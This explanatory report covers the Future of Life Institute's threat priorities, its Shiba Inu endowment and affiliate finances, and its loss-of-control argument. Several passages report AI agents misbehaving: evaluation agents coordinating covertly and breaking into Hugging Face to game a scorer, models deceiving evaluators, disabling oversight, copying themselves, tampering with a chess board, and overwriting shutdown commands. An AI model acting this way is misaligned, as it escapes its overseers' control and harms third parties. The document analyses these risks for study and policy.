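# The Future of Life Institute's threat priorities and its cryptocurrency endowment

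## What is the Future of Life Institute, and which dangers does it name?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology and makes grants to people who study or reduce them. It has staff in the United States and Europe, and most of its work concerns artificial intelligence. Outside the field, people know it mainly for an open letter of March 2023 in which it asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI tokens of the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu with a book value of about $666 million. FLI had spent less than half a million dollars the year before. Since the gift, it has been largely free to choose which dangers its campaigns and grants address.

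### Founding and structure

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March, while FLI's *Our history* puts it in May, the month of the launch event at MIT. According to FLI's *About us*, volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the organisation at first. The founders took no pay for years, and the yearly public tax returns (Form 990) collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* list zero compensation for every officer from 2014 to 2020.

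FLI's *Our people* lists all five founders as current board members, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The board and internal teams decide FLI's policy positions, according to its *Finances*. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff.

In FLI's *Our mission* the founders' purpose is to "steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". The work towards it falls into four lines:

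- Policy and research. Staff advise lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations, and argue for particular laws and treaties. FLI pushed, for example, to bring general-purpose AI systems within the scope of the EU's AI Act.
- Communications. This team makes films, a podcast, advertisements and a monthly newsletter, and runs a yearly award for people who helped to avert a catastrophe.
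- Grantmaking. FLI publishes requests for proposals (public calls that set out what it wants to fund), holds contests and pays fellowships to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. It also pays partner organisations for work that supports its own projects. It doesn't consider unsolicited requests.
- Futures. FLI introduced this programme in January 2024 to work on what a good outcome from AI would look like. One of its earliest projects was the Windfall Trust, on how to share out the wealth that advanced AI might produce.

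FLI lists three focus areas: artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. On its homepage in March 2025, it called these the "three major risks" that concerned it. The list slightly overstates the priority FLI gives to biotechnology. In its mission statement, FLI says it currently focuses on advanced AI, militarised AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms", and mentions biological risk only afterwards, alongside climate change and biodiversity, as a topic it also pursues.

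### Three dangers inside one focus area

Loss of control, autonomous weapons and AI-driven power concentration all belong to the AI focus area.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) ties this danger above all to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI argues that such systems could deceive people, pursue their own objectives, bypass safeguards and copy themselves. The AI need not be malicious. FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an advanced system assigned to maximise a company's profits, which might use drastic methods that nobody predicted.

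FLI's August 2026 newsletter also covered a real, smaller case, "a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI". This is almost certainly the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had traded messages on an unsanctioned board during a cyber evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined the break-in. OpenAI wrote in its own technical report that month that it moved to contain the agents after finding that they were the likely attackers. The case meets only half of the definition, because the agents acted against their makers' wishes but people could still stop them.

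An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. A drone that a soldier steers onto a target doesn't qualify, but it would if software picked the target and struck without a person's approval. FLI's *Communications* describes these weapons more narrowly, as those "where kill decisions are fully delegated to algorithms". FLI's best-known illustration is *Slaughterbots*, a fictional short film from November 2017 in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill particular people.

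FLI uses the term "AI-driven power concentration" for AI putting wealth, information or political authority into very few hands, or into no human hands. It describes three forms. Governments could use AI to watch and control their populations. AI companies could grow into near-monopolies with more power than elected governments. AI systems themselves could hold power at humanity's expense. FLI argues that social media has already shown how AI can be used to manipulate public debate. Its main worry about the governmental and corporate forms is that they may be irreversible, because a group with enough power in several domains at once could lock in its own control.

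The dangers overlap. FLI links power concentration to loss of control by arguing that an AI capable of running large parts of politics and the economy for its owners could also run them on its own, which is why the definition includes "no human hands". FLI also warns that militaries could lose control of a high-performing system that they designed to do harm. Weapons that need no soldiers also concentrate power, because a ruler can use them without soldiers' consent. *AI Risk*, from the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, lists autonomous weaponry and surveillance together under "Concentration of Power". FLI's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asks whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" directly before demanding that such decisions not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

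Because the dangers overlap, one grant can count under two of them, and any tally by danger involves some judgement. The remedies can conflict, though. To prevent loss of control, FLI wants licensing, audits and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, all of which limit who may build the most powerful systems. To prevent power concentration, it wants competitive markets with many participants. A licensing regime that only the largest firms could afford would help with loss of control but worsen power concentration. FLI's position is coherent if the strictest rules apply only near superintelligence and leave the rest of AI open to many firms. This is roughly what it proposes, but much would depend on where a regulator drew the line.

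### FLI before the gift

FLI became a funder within months of its launch. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists, and published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised $10 million for such research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

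FLI published its request for proposals the same month, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces the full text. FLI offered about $6 million through project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of $500,000 to $2 million for a research centre on AI policy. Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. Very roughly, FLI expected half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. The suggested questions already touched on all three dangers to some degree. They included how to keep meaningful human control over a system once it is running, whether to ban some categories of autonomous weapons, and how a society with little employment could flourish.

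FLI received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, Tegmark (2015) reported that March in *AI grant results*. It invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that had followed the process closely, added $1,186,000 because it thought good projects would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes this decision and reports that Musk capped his funding for the round at $6 million. He also required FLI to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years, which made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund.

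In July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, according to the press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. Others went to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute project on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values, a study by Michael Webb of Stanford on AI's economic effects, and a project by Heather Roff on keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". FLI now gives the total as $6.5 million, and its *Grantmaking work* lists only 34 grants under the 2015 programme. Perhaps some awards shrank or fell through.

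Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round's grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned about researchers who present their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. Many of the grants were small, at around $60,000 a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. In July 2018 FLI awarded another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks (Conn, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, 2018).

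Between those rounds, FLI drew up the Asilomar AI Principles out of a January 2017 conference of academic and industry researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018. FLI's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the principle that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth and should be planned for with "commensurate care and resources". Another principle, quoted in the online explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". FLI was therefore concerned about who would control powerful AI four years before Buterin's gift.

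All this ran on little money. The tax returns give these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2015 | 2.11 | 1.70 |
| 2016 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| 2017 | 2.31 | 1.95 |
| 2018 | 2.72 | 2.99 |
| 2019 | 2.38 | 1.28 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

FLI spent about $11.1 million from 2015 to 2020, and $17.4 million in 2024 alone. The earlier total may leave out some of the research that FLI chose, because grants from the 2015 call went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The donor to such a fund recommends grants and the public charity that holds it makes them, so the payments can appear in the charity's books.

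FLI also relied on few donors. Besides Musk, there was Open Philanthropy, which made general-support grants to FLI every year from 2016 to 2020, totaling $726,000. The 2020 grant of $176,000 would be more than a third of FLI's income that year if all of it arrived then.

### Four signs of priority

A threat priority is a danger that an organisation singles out for effort. FLI publishes no ranking of its dangers, so its priorities have to be inferred from its statements, campaigns, in-house spending and grants. In 2016 its grants alone suggested an AI organisation, but its campaign plans suggested that nuclear weapons also mattered a good deal. Nearly all of its grant money at the time was going to the 37 AI projects. Yet its plans for that year, which it gave to Open Philanthropy when it applied for support, included a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in makers of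 new nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2016) puts the campaign's budget at about $100,000, half of it for research into which companies to name and $45,000 for student organisers. FLI also planned to spend at least $150,000 on another AI safety conference and about $150,000 on its two communications staff.

FLI gives up almost nothing by naming a danger in a statement, so it can name every one. One sentence of its AI position lists chemical and biological attacks, nuclear escalation, political chaos, power concentration, economic disempowerment and loss of control. A danger's appearance on such a list is weak evidence that FLI prioritizes it. A specific demand, such as the 15-year moratorium, is stronger evidence because others can hold FLI to it.

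Campaigns take staff time and reputation, but FLI's choice of campaigns also depends on opportunity. In 2017, for example, it gathered the support of 3,700 scientists for a treaty banning nuclear weapons while the United Nations was negotiating one. A petition like that costs much less than a research programme, so FLI can campaign prominently on a danger while spending little on it.

FLI sorts its published accounts by type of expense, so they don't show how its staff divide their time between threats such as weapons and superintelligence. In 2024, 49% of its spending went to grants to other organisations, 20% to personnel, 13% to contractors and professional fees, and 11% to media and outreach.

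One can sort grants by danger because they come with a recipient and usually a sum and a purpose, but they are an imperfect guide to FLI's priorities. A small grant total for weapons doesn't by itself show a lack of interest, because a push for a weapons treaty mostly needs diplomats, lawyers and films, while a laboratory can absorb millions of dollars for alignment research. Some grants are campaign spending, such as FLI's payments to partner organisations for films about autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research also applies, since a grant's stated topic may not match the work.

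Musk gave his $10 million for AI research, so FLI could not have spent it on nuclear disarmament even if its board had thought that danger more urgent. Buterin's gift, by FLI's account, was unconditional, so the grants FLI made from it are a better guide to FLI's own ranking of dangers than anything it funded in 2015.

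## How did a gift of memecoins become an endowment, and who controls it now?

The Shiba Inu tokens (SHIB) that Buterin gave to FLI had come to him as an unsolicited gift. The creator of this memecoin, or joke cryptocurrency, launched it in August 2020 under the alias Ryoshi and gave Buterin half of all the tokens. In a "woofpaper", a parody of the white papers that usually introduce a new cryptocurrency, Ryoshi wrote that SHIB would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin didn't "rug us", meaning sell. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) recount this history in Fortune's *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* describes the transfer as a marketing stunt that let the coin's promoters advertise that Buterin owned half the supply.

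### The donations of May 2021

The tokens soon had a book value of more than $1 billion, and Buterin wanted to get rid of them before the price collapsed. He described what he did in a March 2026 post on X, according to a news article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number kept in his closet. He had to add it to another 78-digit number on a paper in his backpack. These were presumably two halves of a private key, the secret number that lets its holder move cryptocurrency.

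Buterin sold what he could for ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities. A commenter in the forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated USD54M in ETH to GiveWell* listed other gifts from the same period, including about $4 million in ETH to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing. Buterin then gave half of his remaining SHIB to FLI and half to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis, which spent part of it on medical infrastructure there and passed part to Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative.

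CryptoRelief's half was worth an estimated $1.2 billion when Buterin announced the transfer on May 12, 2021. It consisted of more than 50 trillion SHIB plus some other memecoins. The announcement alone drove SHIB down 33%, wiping out nearly $4 billion of its total market value. Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably raise far less than that estimate, because the SHIB market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens. He advised selling slowly. FLI faced the same problem with its own half.

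FLI had shown Buterin a roadmap covering all the major categories of risk. He has since publicly criticised FLI's direction, but he has no say over the money.

### What the tokens were worth

Several figures for the size of the gift are in circulation, and most are correct but measure different things. A charity records a donated asset at its market value on receipt. If it later sells the asset for less, it records the loss separately and does not change the original figure. FLI's 2021 tax return therefore includes $665.9 million of non-cash gifts, the book value of the tokens. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, Politico, 2024) rounded this down. FLI's total contributions for 2021 were $670.5 million because it also received $4.6 million in other donations.

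Neither figure is the amount FLI could spend. The table tracks the money from the start of 2021 to the end of 2022, in millions of dollars. It combines the tax returns collected by ProPublica with the 2022 accounts in FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, which cover 2022 and 2023. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| **Net assets, start of 2021** | **2.4** |
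| Non-cash gifts, mainly SHIB | +665.9 |
| Other contributions | +4.6 |
| Investment income | +2.6 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −123.6 |
| Spending, including grants | −16.1 |
| Other changes | +1.2 |
| **Net assets, end of 2021** | **537.1** |
| Donations and investment income | +4.4 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −90.0 |
| Other investment losses | −60.8 |
| Grants | −372.7 |
| Other spending | −6.3 |
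| **Net assets, end of 2022** | **11.6** |

If FLI sold all its SHIB in 2021, and if the whole $123.6 million loss came from those sales, it raised about $542 million, or 81% of book value. That would be a good result for tokens with so few buyers. Buterin's later figure, "something like $500M", roughly matches both these proceeds and FLI's net assets at the end of the year.

But FLI may not have finished selling by then. At the end of 2021 it held $78.0 million in cash and savings and $335.0 million in securities, so it had converted at least three quarters of its assets into more conventional holdings. It listed another $123.9 million only as "other assets", some or all of which may have been cryptocurrency. A year later, its balance sheet listed digital assets separately, at $28,400.

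The 2022 losses are harder to attribute to SHIB, since most of FLI's money was in securities by then and both shares and cryptocurrencies had a bad year. FLI reported a $90.0 million loss on sales in its tax return (Form 990) and a $150.8 million loss in its financial statements. Both figures can be right, because Form 990 leaves unrealised losses (falls in the value of unsold assets) out of income. The extra $60.8 million probably reflects the fall in value of assets that FLI gave away that year instead of selling. FLI gave one affiliate alone $112.6 million in publicly traded securities.

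Investment losses over the two years came to $274.4 million, or 41% of the gift's book value. That left closer to $400 million to spend or pass on, so $666 million far overstates the money behind FLI's campaigns and grants.

### Where $372.7 million went in 2022

In 2022 FLI made $372.7 million in grants, which almost emptied its own accounts. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) didn't mention these transfers. It reported that FLI had spent $4.4 million on its activities, taken in about $10,000 and covered the difference "out of our endowment". It named Buterin as the donor of a large gift in 2021 but didn't give the amount. In March 2024 Bordelon still described FLI's fortune as previously unreported, although the figures were in its tax returns.

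FLI can defend the $4.4 million as the cost of its own activities, since moving money to an affiliate isn't a programme. But leaving out the transfer hid FLI's most important financial decision that year.

The recipients appear in Schedule I, the part of Form 990 that lists grants to US organisations. Websites that republish these lists can get the years wrong. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, dates FLI's largest grant, $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, to 2025, but FLI's grants for all of 2025 totalled $26.7 million. The Lightcone Foundation opened in 2022, and its first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, records the same sum, $162,587,667, as income from related organisations that year. Kindora also dates a $25.0 million grant for the Future of Life Foundation to 2025, while Cause IQ, another database, dates it to 2022.

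Three smaller grants on Kindora's list, worth $4.2 million together, also belong to 2022, because the yearly grant counts and totals on Grantable, a similar site, rule out any other year. They bring the identified 2022 grants to $191.8 million.

About $180.9 million, nearly half of the total, remains unaccounted for. It didn't go to the Lightcone Foundation or the Future of Life Foundation that year, since their reported income leaves no room for it. Small grants and payments to individuals can't explain it either, since the gap between FLI's total and listed grants was only about $1 million in 2023 and $2 million in 2024. Schedule I covers only US organisations, so it would omit a recipient abroad. The databases may also have dropped an entry. FLI's full 2022 return should settle the question.

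The money from the gift that can be traced to a holder is spread as follows.

| Holder | What it received | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million from FLI in 2022, $6.5 million in 2023 | $174.4 million in total assets, probably at the end of 2024 |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million from FLI in 2022 | $25.0 million in income for 2022; no later asset figure |
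| Donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10 million from FLI in 2021, $10 million from Lightcone in 2022, $10.8 million from Lightcone in 2023–24 | Balance not public |
| FLI itself | | $4.3 million in net assets at the end of 2025 |
| Unidentified | $180.9 million from FLI in 2022 | Unknown |

Lightcone said in its 2022 return that it had set up the donor-advised fund and "closely advises and monitors" what the fund pays out. Community foundations usually follow their donors' recommendations. The foundations report only the total held in all their donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is still there. The arrangement also explains why FLI's 2022 annual report lists an "amount recommended" for each grant.

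Kindora gives Lightcone's $174.4 million without a date, but the figure is almost certainly for 2024. Lightcone spent $34.1 million in the same year. Kindora lists nine Lightcone grants under "2026", worth $46.0 million in total, including $4.25 million and $21.05 million to FLI. FLI received $4.9 million in contributions in 2023 and $21.1 million in 2024, so the two grants almost certainly belong to those years respectively. The other eight grants total only $24.9 million, too little for a year with $34.1 million in spending, so that year must include the $21.05 million grant.

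Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022. It then received $6.5 million from FLI and gave away about $46 million, yet it ended 2024 with more than it started with. That would have required roughly $66 million in investment gains or new gifts. The money could have come from investments, since Lightcone held 88% of its assets in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022 and shares rose strongly over the next two years.

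### In what sense it is an endowment

Strictly, an endowment is money that a donor gives on condition that the charity keeps the principal and spends only the returns. Buterin's gift had no such condition. FLI now refers to its "funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a board has decided to invest for the long run. The board can reverse that decision at any time.

FLI holds hardly any of these funds in its own name. At the end of 2025 it had $4.3 million in net assets, none under donor restrictions, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year. This would last about five weeks at its 2025 rate of spending. Affiliates, above all Lightcone, must therefore hold most of what FLI calls its endowment.

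On its first Form 990, Lightcone reported that it held no endowments, including the kind that a board creates, but classed all of its $147.7 million as restricted by the donor. The donor was FLI, so the restriction presumably ties the money to the group's charitable mission without limiting how fast Lightcone can spend it.

Lightcone is a supporting organisation, which in US tax law means a charity that exists to help another charity. It formally supports the Future of Life Foundation. FLI appears to have the same status, although it is much better known than the foundation. FLI's 2025 accounts cite the section of the tax code for supporting organisations, and its 2024 return, as copied by Grantable, begins its mission with the words "to support the Future of Life Foundation".

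Tax law is a likely reason for this. A US charity normally avoids being classed as a private foundation by getting a substantial share of its support, often a third, from the general public. A single gift of $666 million makes that test very hard to pass. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income, have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year and face strict limits on transactions with insiders. Supporting organisations avoid the classification because they are tied to a publicly supported charity.

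### FLI's income and spending since the gift

The arrangement produces strange yearly totals for FLI. This table gives them in millions of dollars. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come mostly from ProPublica, and those for 2025 come from the audited statements.

| Year | Income | Of which from Lightcone | Grants made | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0 | under 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 549.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
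| 2022 | −85.6 | 0 | 372.7 | 379.0 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 21.1 | about 8.5 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 26.7 | 46.2 |

Income for 2022 is negative because the tax return subtracts the loss on sales. The 2024 grants figure is 49% of total spending, the share FLI published for that year.

FLI's spending totals for 2021 and 2023 include transfers that paid for no work at the time, which makes spending look flat from 2021 to 2024 if 2022 is left out. Of the $16.1 million in 2021, $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In 2023 FLI gave $6.5 million to Lightcone and got $4.25 million back in or around the same year. Without the Lightcone transfer, FLI spent about $9.8 million in 2023. Its spending rose to $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025, nearly five times the 2023 level. The audited statements don't name the recipients of the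 2025 grants, so some of that money may also have stayed within the group.

Grants made up about $18 million of the $29 million increase in FLI's spending in 2025. FLI also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications that year, around three times as much as in 2024, and $5.0 million on payroll. Lightcone made this growth possible by more than doubling its payments to FLI. FLI's auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of its income. That donor's share of contributions alone was even higher, since everyone other than Lightcone gave a combined $36,821 in 2025.

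### Who sits on the boards

In 2022, the latest year with a full list, four of FLI's five directors made up the whole board of Lightcone. Tegmark was president, Aguirre secretary and Chita-Tegmark treasurer, and Tallinn was an ordinary director. Krakovna, the fifth FLI director, was not on the board. Lightcone disclosed a family relationship between its president and treasurer, who are married. It had no employees, and its three officers each reported working one hour a week for Lightcone.

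Aguirre was also president of the Future of Life Foundation in 2022, and Chita-Tegmark was its treasurer. Lightcone reported that the same people made up a majority of the two foundations' directors. According to the 2025 statements, Aguirre sits on the boards of Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, the Windfall Trust and Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity charity.

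The affiliates share costs as well as directors. FLI pays staff and other bills for several of them and claims the money back. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed it $959,308 and the Beneficial AI Foundation, another related non-profit, owed it $163,034. FLI owed the Future of Life Foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. These sums are small next to Lightcone's grants, but they make it harder to separate FLI's own work from its affiliates' work.

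Some of the directors are now paid. In 2022 FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. All three were among the four directors of Lightcone, which began funding FLI the next year. Lightcone counted one director as independent, by elimination probably Tallinn. In 2024 FLI paid Aguirre $474,839 and a related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees, but its accounts do not name them.

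Related charities often share directors, and Lightcone is a type of supporting organisation that must have common supervision with the charity it supports. Lightcone reported in 2022 that its board had monitored conflicts of interest throughout the year and found none. FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy and an independent auditor, which gave its 2025 accounts a clean opinion in June 2026.

An auditor checks whether the numbers are right, not whether the money went to the right cause. Most charities that seek grants have to persuade a funder who might refuse, but FLI's directors ask a foundation that, at least in 2022, consisted entirely of FLI directors. No outsider therefore has to approve FLI's choice of dangers before it gets the money. Its spending is a useful guide to its priorities because it reflects the preferences of a handful of people, with little influence from donors. There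 is also little to stop those people if they make a mistake.

### How long the money lasts

Lightcone had $174.4 million at the end of 2024 and gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. It also makes grants to others, about $13 million in 2024. The table estimates when Lightcone would run out of money if it kept paying FLI at the 2025 rate and received no new gifts. The 7% return is only an illustration.

| Lightcone's yearly payments | No investment return | 7% return a year |
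|---|---|---|
| $45.2 million, to FLI only | late 2028 | second half of 2029 |
| $58.2 million, to FLI and others | end of 2027 | mid-2028 |

On these assumptions, the money would last roughly two to four years from the end of 2025. An endowment meant to last indefinitely usually pays out around 5% a year, which for Lightcone would be $8.7 million. Lightcone gave FLI more than five times that in 2025. On its finances page, FLI describes the gift as a source of "long-term stability", which is hard to reconcile with this rate of spending unless there is more money elsewhere.

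There might be more money. If the unidentified $180.9 million from 2022 is still intact and available to FLI, it would cover about another four years of Lightcone's payments at the 2025 level. But 5% of the two sums together is only $17.8 million a year, so FLI would still be spending down its capital. The Future of Life Foundation's money and whatever remains in the donor-advised fund would add only months.

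The fast spending may well be deliberate. In its 2022 annual report, FLI wrote of "serious, perhaps unprecedented, challenges over the coming decade". If its directors think the next few years will decide how AI turns out, they have little reason to save money for 2040. The 2025 rate may also be a peak, and one year is weak evidence of a plan.

### The rules on outside money

If Lightcone's funds do run down, FLI's funding rules will limit where it can look for money. FLI says on its finances page that it turns down money from the big technology companies and from any firm trying to develop artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. This is a change for an organisation whose first grant programme ran on Musk's own money. FLI also takes no government funding. These rules protect its credibility when it campaigns for strict regulation of the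 companies it refuses money from, and it has given up little by following them while Lightcone pays nearly all its bills.

The rules apply to companies and governments but don't mention individuals who own shares in AI companies, so a founder or an investor could apparently give in a personal capacity. FLI says that Buterin, its "largest donor by far", has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn, who has donated to FLI in the past, votes as one of its five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. According to FLI, no other past or present donor influences its positions.

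FLI also says it continually seeks to diversify its funding, and it counts more than 1,800 donations since its founding, up from 1,500 in its 2022 report. But it has hardly tried to diversify, and its auditors recorded no fundraising activity in 2025. To replace Lightcone, it would have to raise about $45 million a year from private donors with no connection to the largest AI companies.

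## How does FLI argue that people could lose control of AI, and what has it funded against that?

FLI's fullest case that people could lose control of AI comes from two long texts by its president, Anthony Aguirre, in 2025. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) described the danger and proposed laws against it, adding that the essay gave his own opinions, which are compatible with FLI's official position but not part of it. *Control Inversion*, which came later that year, argues that superintelligent AI would take power from people instead of giving it to them. It contains no policy proposals, and FLI lists it among its own projects. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that *Control Inversion* gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

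### The argument

Aguirre starts with the AGI that companies are trying to build. The term normally stands for artificial general intelligence, but he redefines it as a system with high autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and learning new ones) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). Machines with one or two of these properties are already common. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent but narrow and passive, while a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. When Aguirre was writing, only humans combined all three. A machine that did so could replace a worker outright, and labour costs make up a large part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so companies have a strong reason to build one.

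Aguirre thought it could happen soon, citing forecasters who in early 2025 gave a 25% chance of AGI, by some definition, within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site he helped create, were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a more demanding one. The first date is within the two-to-five-year range he cited, but the second is more than two years past it.

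The next premise is that developers don't know how to make such a system obey or care. They train a neural network by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it scores well on a task, but nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Aguirre divides alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, into three parts: working out what people want, getting a system to act on it consistently, and getting the system to care about it. He thinks developers have no method for the last part, even in theory. A psychopath can know what other people expect and behave accordingly for as long as it suits him, without caring about them.

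An AI's caring about people wouldn't put it under their control either. ChatGPT refuses to help users mix a poison, and Aguirre says it would refuse an OpenAI employee too. Most people would welcome that refusal, but the system is still overriding an instruction. A much more capable system that overrode instructions for what it believed was humanity's good would be out of control by FLI's definition.

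Aguirre argues that an AI that neither obeys people nor cares about them could harm them because it would want some of the same things they do. Money, influence and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal. He compares this with companies, which set out to make a profit and end up lobbying against regulation and hiding unwelcome research. An AI told to reduce pollution would have similar reasons to gather power. Aguirre says that existing models have done some of this in tests, where they have deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere.

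In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that control would fail even if someone solved alignment. He defines meaningful human control by five abilities: people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He imagines a chief executive who lives through about a week for every year that passes at her fast-growing company. Even if her staff are perfectly loyal, each report is out of date by the time she has read it. The 2025 essay has a harsher version, in which a fern tries to control General Motors and gains little from a bylaw that says "do what the fern wants".

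People may also give control away. An executive whose rivals use AI advisers can't risk ignoring hers, and a general can't wait for human staff while an enemy's machines decide in seconds. The advice keeps turning out to be good, so the human role shrinks to clicking "yes". Aguirre considers this the more optimistic scenario, since no machine has to rebel.

Finally, Aguirre expects AI to keep improving past a human level that people might be able to manage. AGI would by definition be better than people at designing AI, so it could improve itself or build its successor. He infers that a race to superintelligence can't be won. The race would end in an agreement, in one side stopping the others, in war, or in several sides reaching superintelligence and losing control of it. To stop the others, one side would have to disarm nuclear powers, which would see the attempt coming and have strong reason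 to attack first.

### The contested premises

Aguirre's claim that AI will seek power rests partly on a theorem and partly on experiments. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on authority over more capable systems, cites the theorem. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to gain and keep power in environments with certain symmetries. For example, an agent might be able to accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is best in three cases out of four. But the theorem covers agents that pursue a reward perfectly, and it averages over possible rewards. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random, so the theorem is a reason for worry but doesn't establish how likely any real system is to seek power.

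The experiments' results are also easy to overinterpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with past decades' attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into what they saw. One of its examples is a test in which AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some altered the board in their own favour, and did so more often after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. This looks more like a response to a hint than a drive for power. In another test, models had to solve maths problems and allow a shutdown partway through. Some overwrote the shutdown command even when the instructions explicitly forbade it, which is harder to attribute to the prompt.

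The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is better evidence than either test, because the target was real and outside the exercise. METR concluded in its August report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This supports Aguirre's point about intermediate goals, since the agents broke into another company's systems with no apparent goal beyond a good score. However, the exercise was a hacking test, so the setting already rewarded break-ins.

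The speed argument also has a gap. Aguirre appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result in control theory which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as there are disturbances it has to counter. That rules out a human steering every move of a superintelligence, but an off switch has only two positions and doesn't need to match the machine's complexity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that people can keep effective control without approving every action if they limit a system's permissions, monitor it automatically and rehearse their response to failures. These methods work only if people can still act when conditions change, and an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but depend on it too much to do so.

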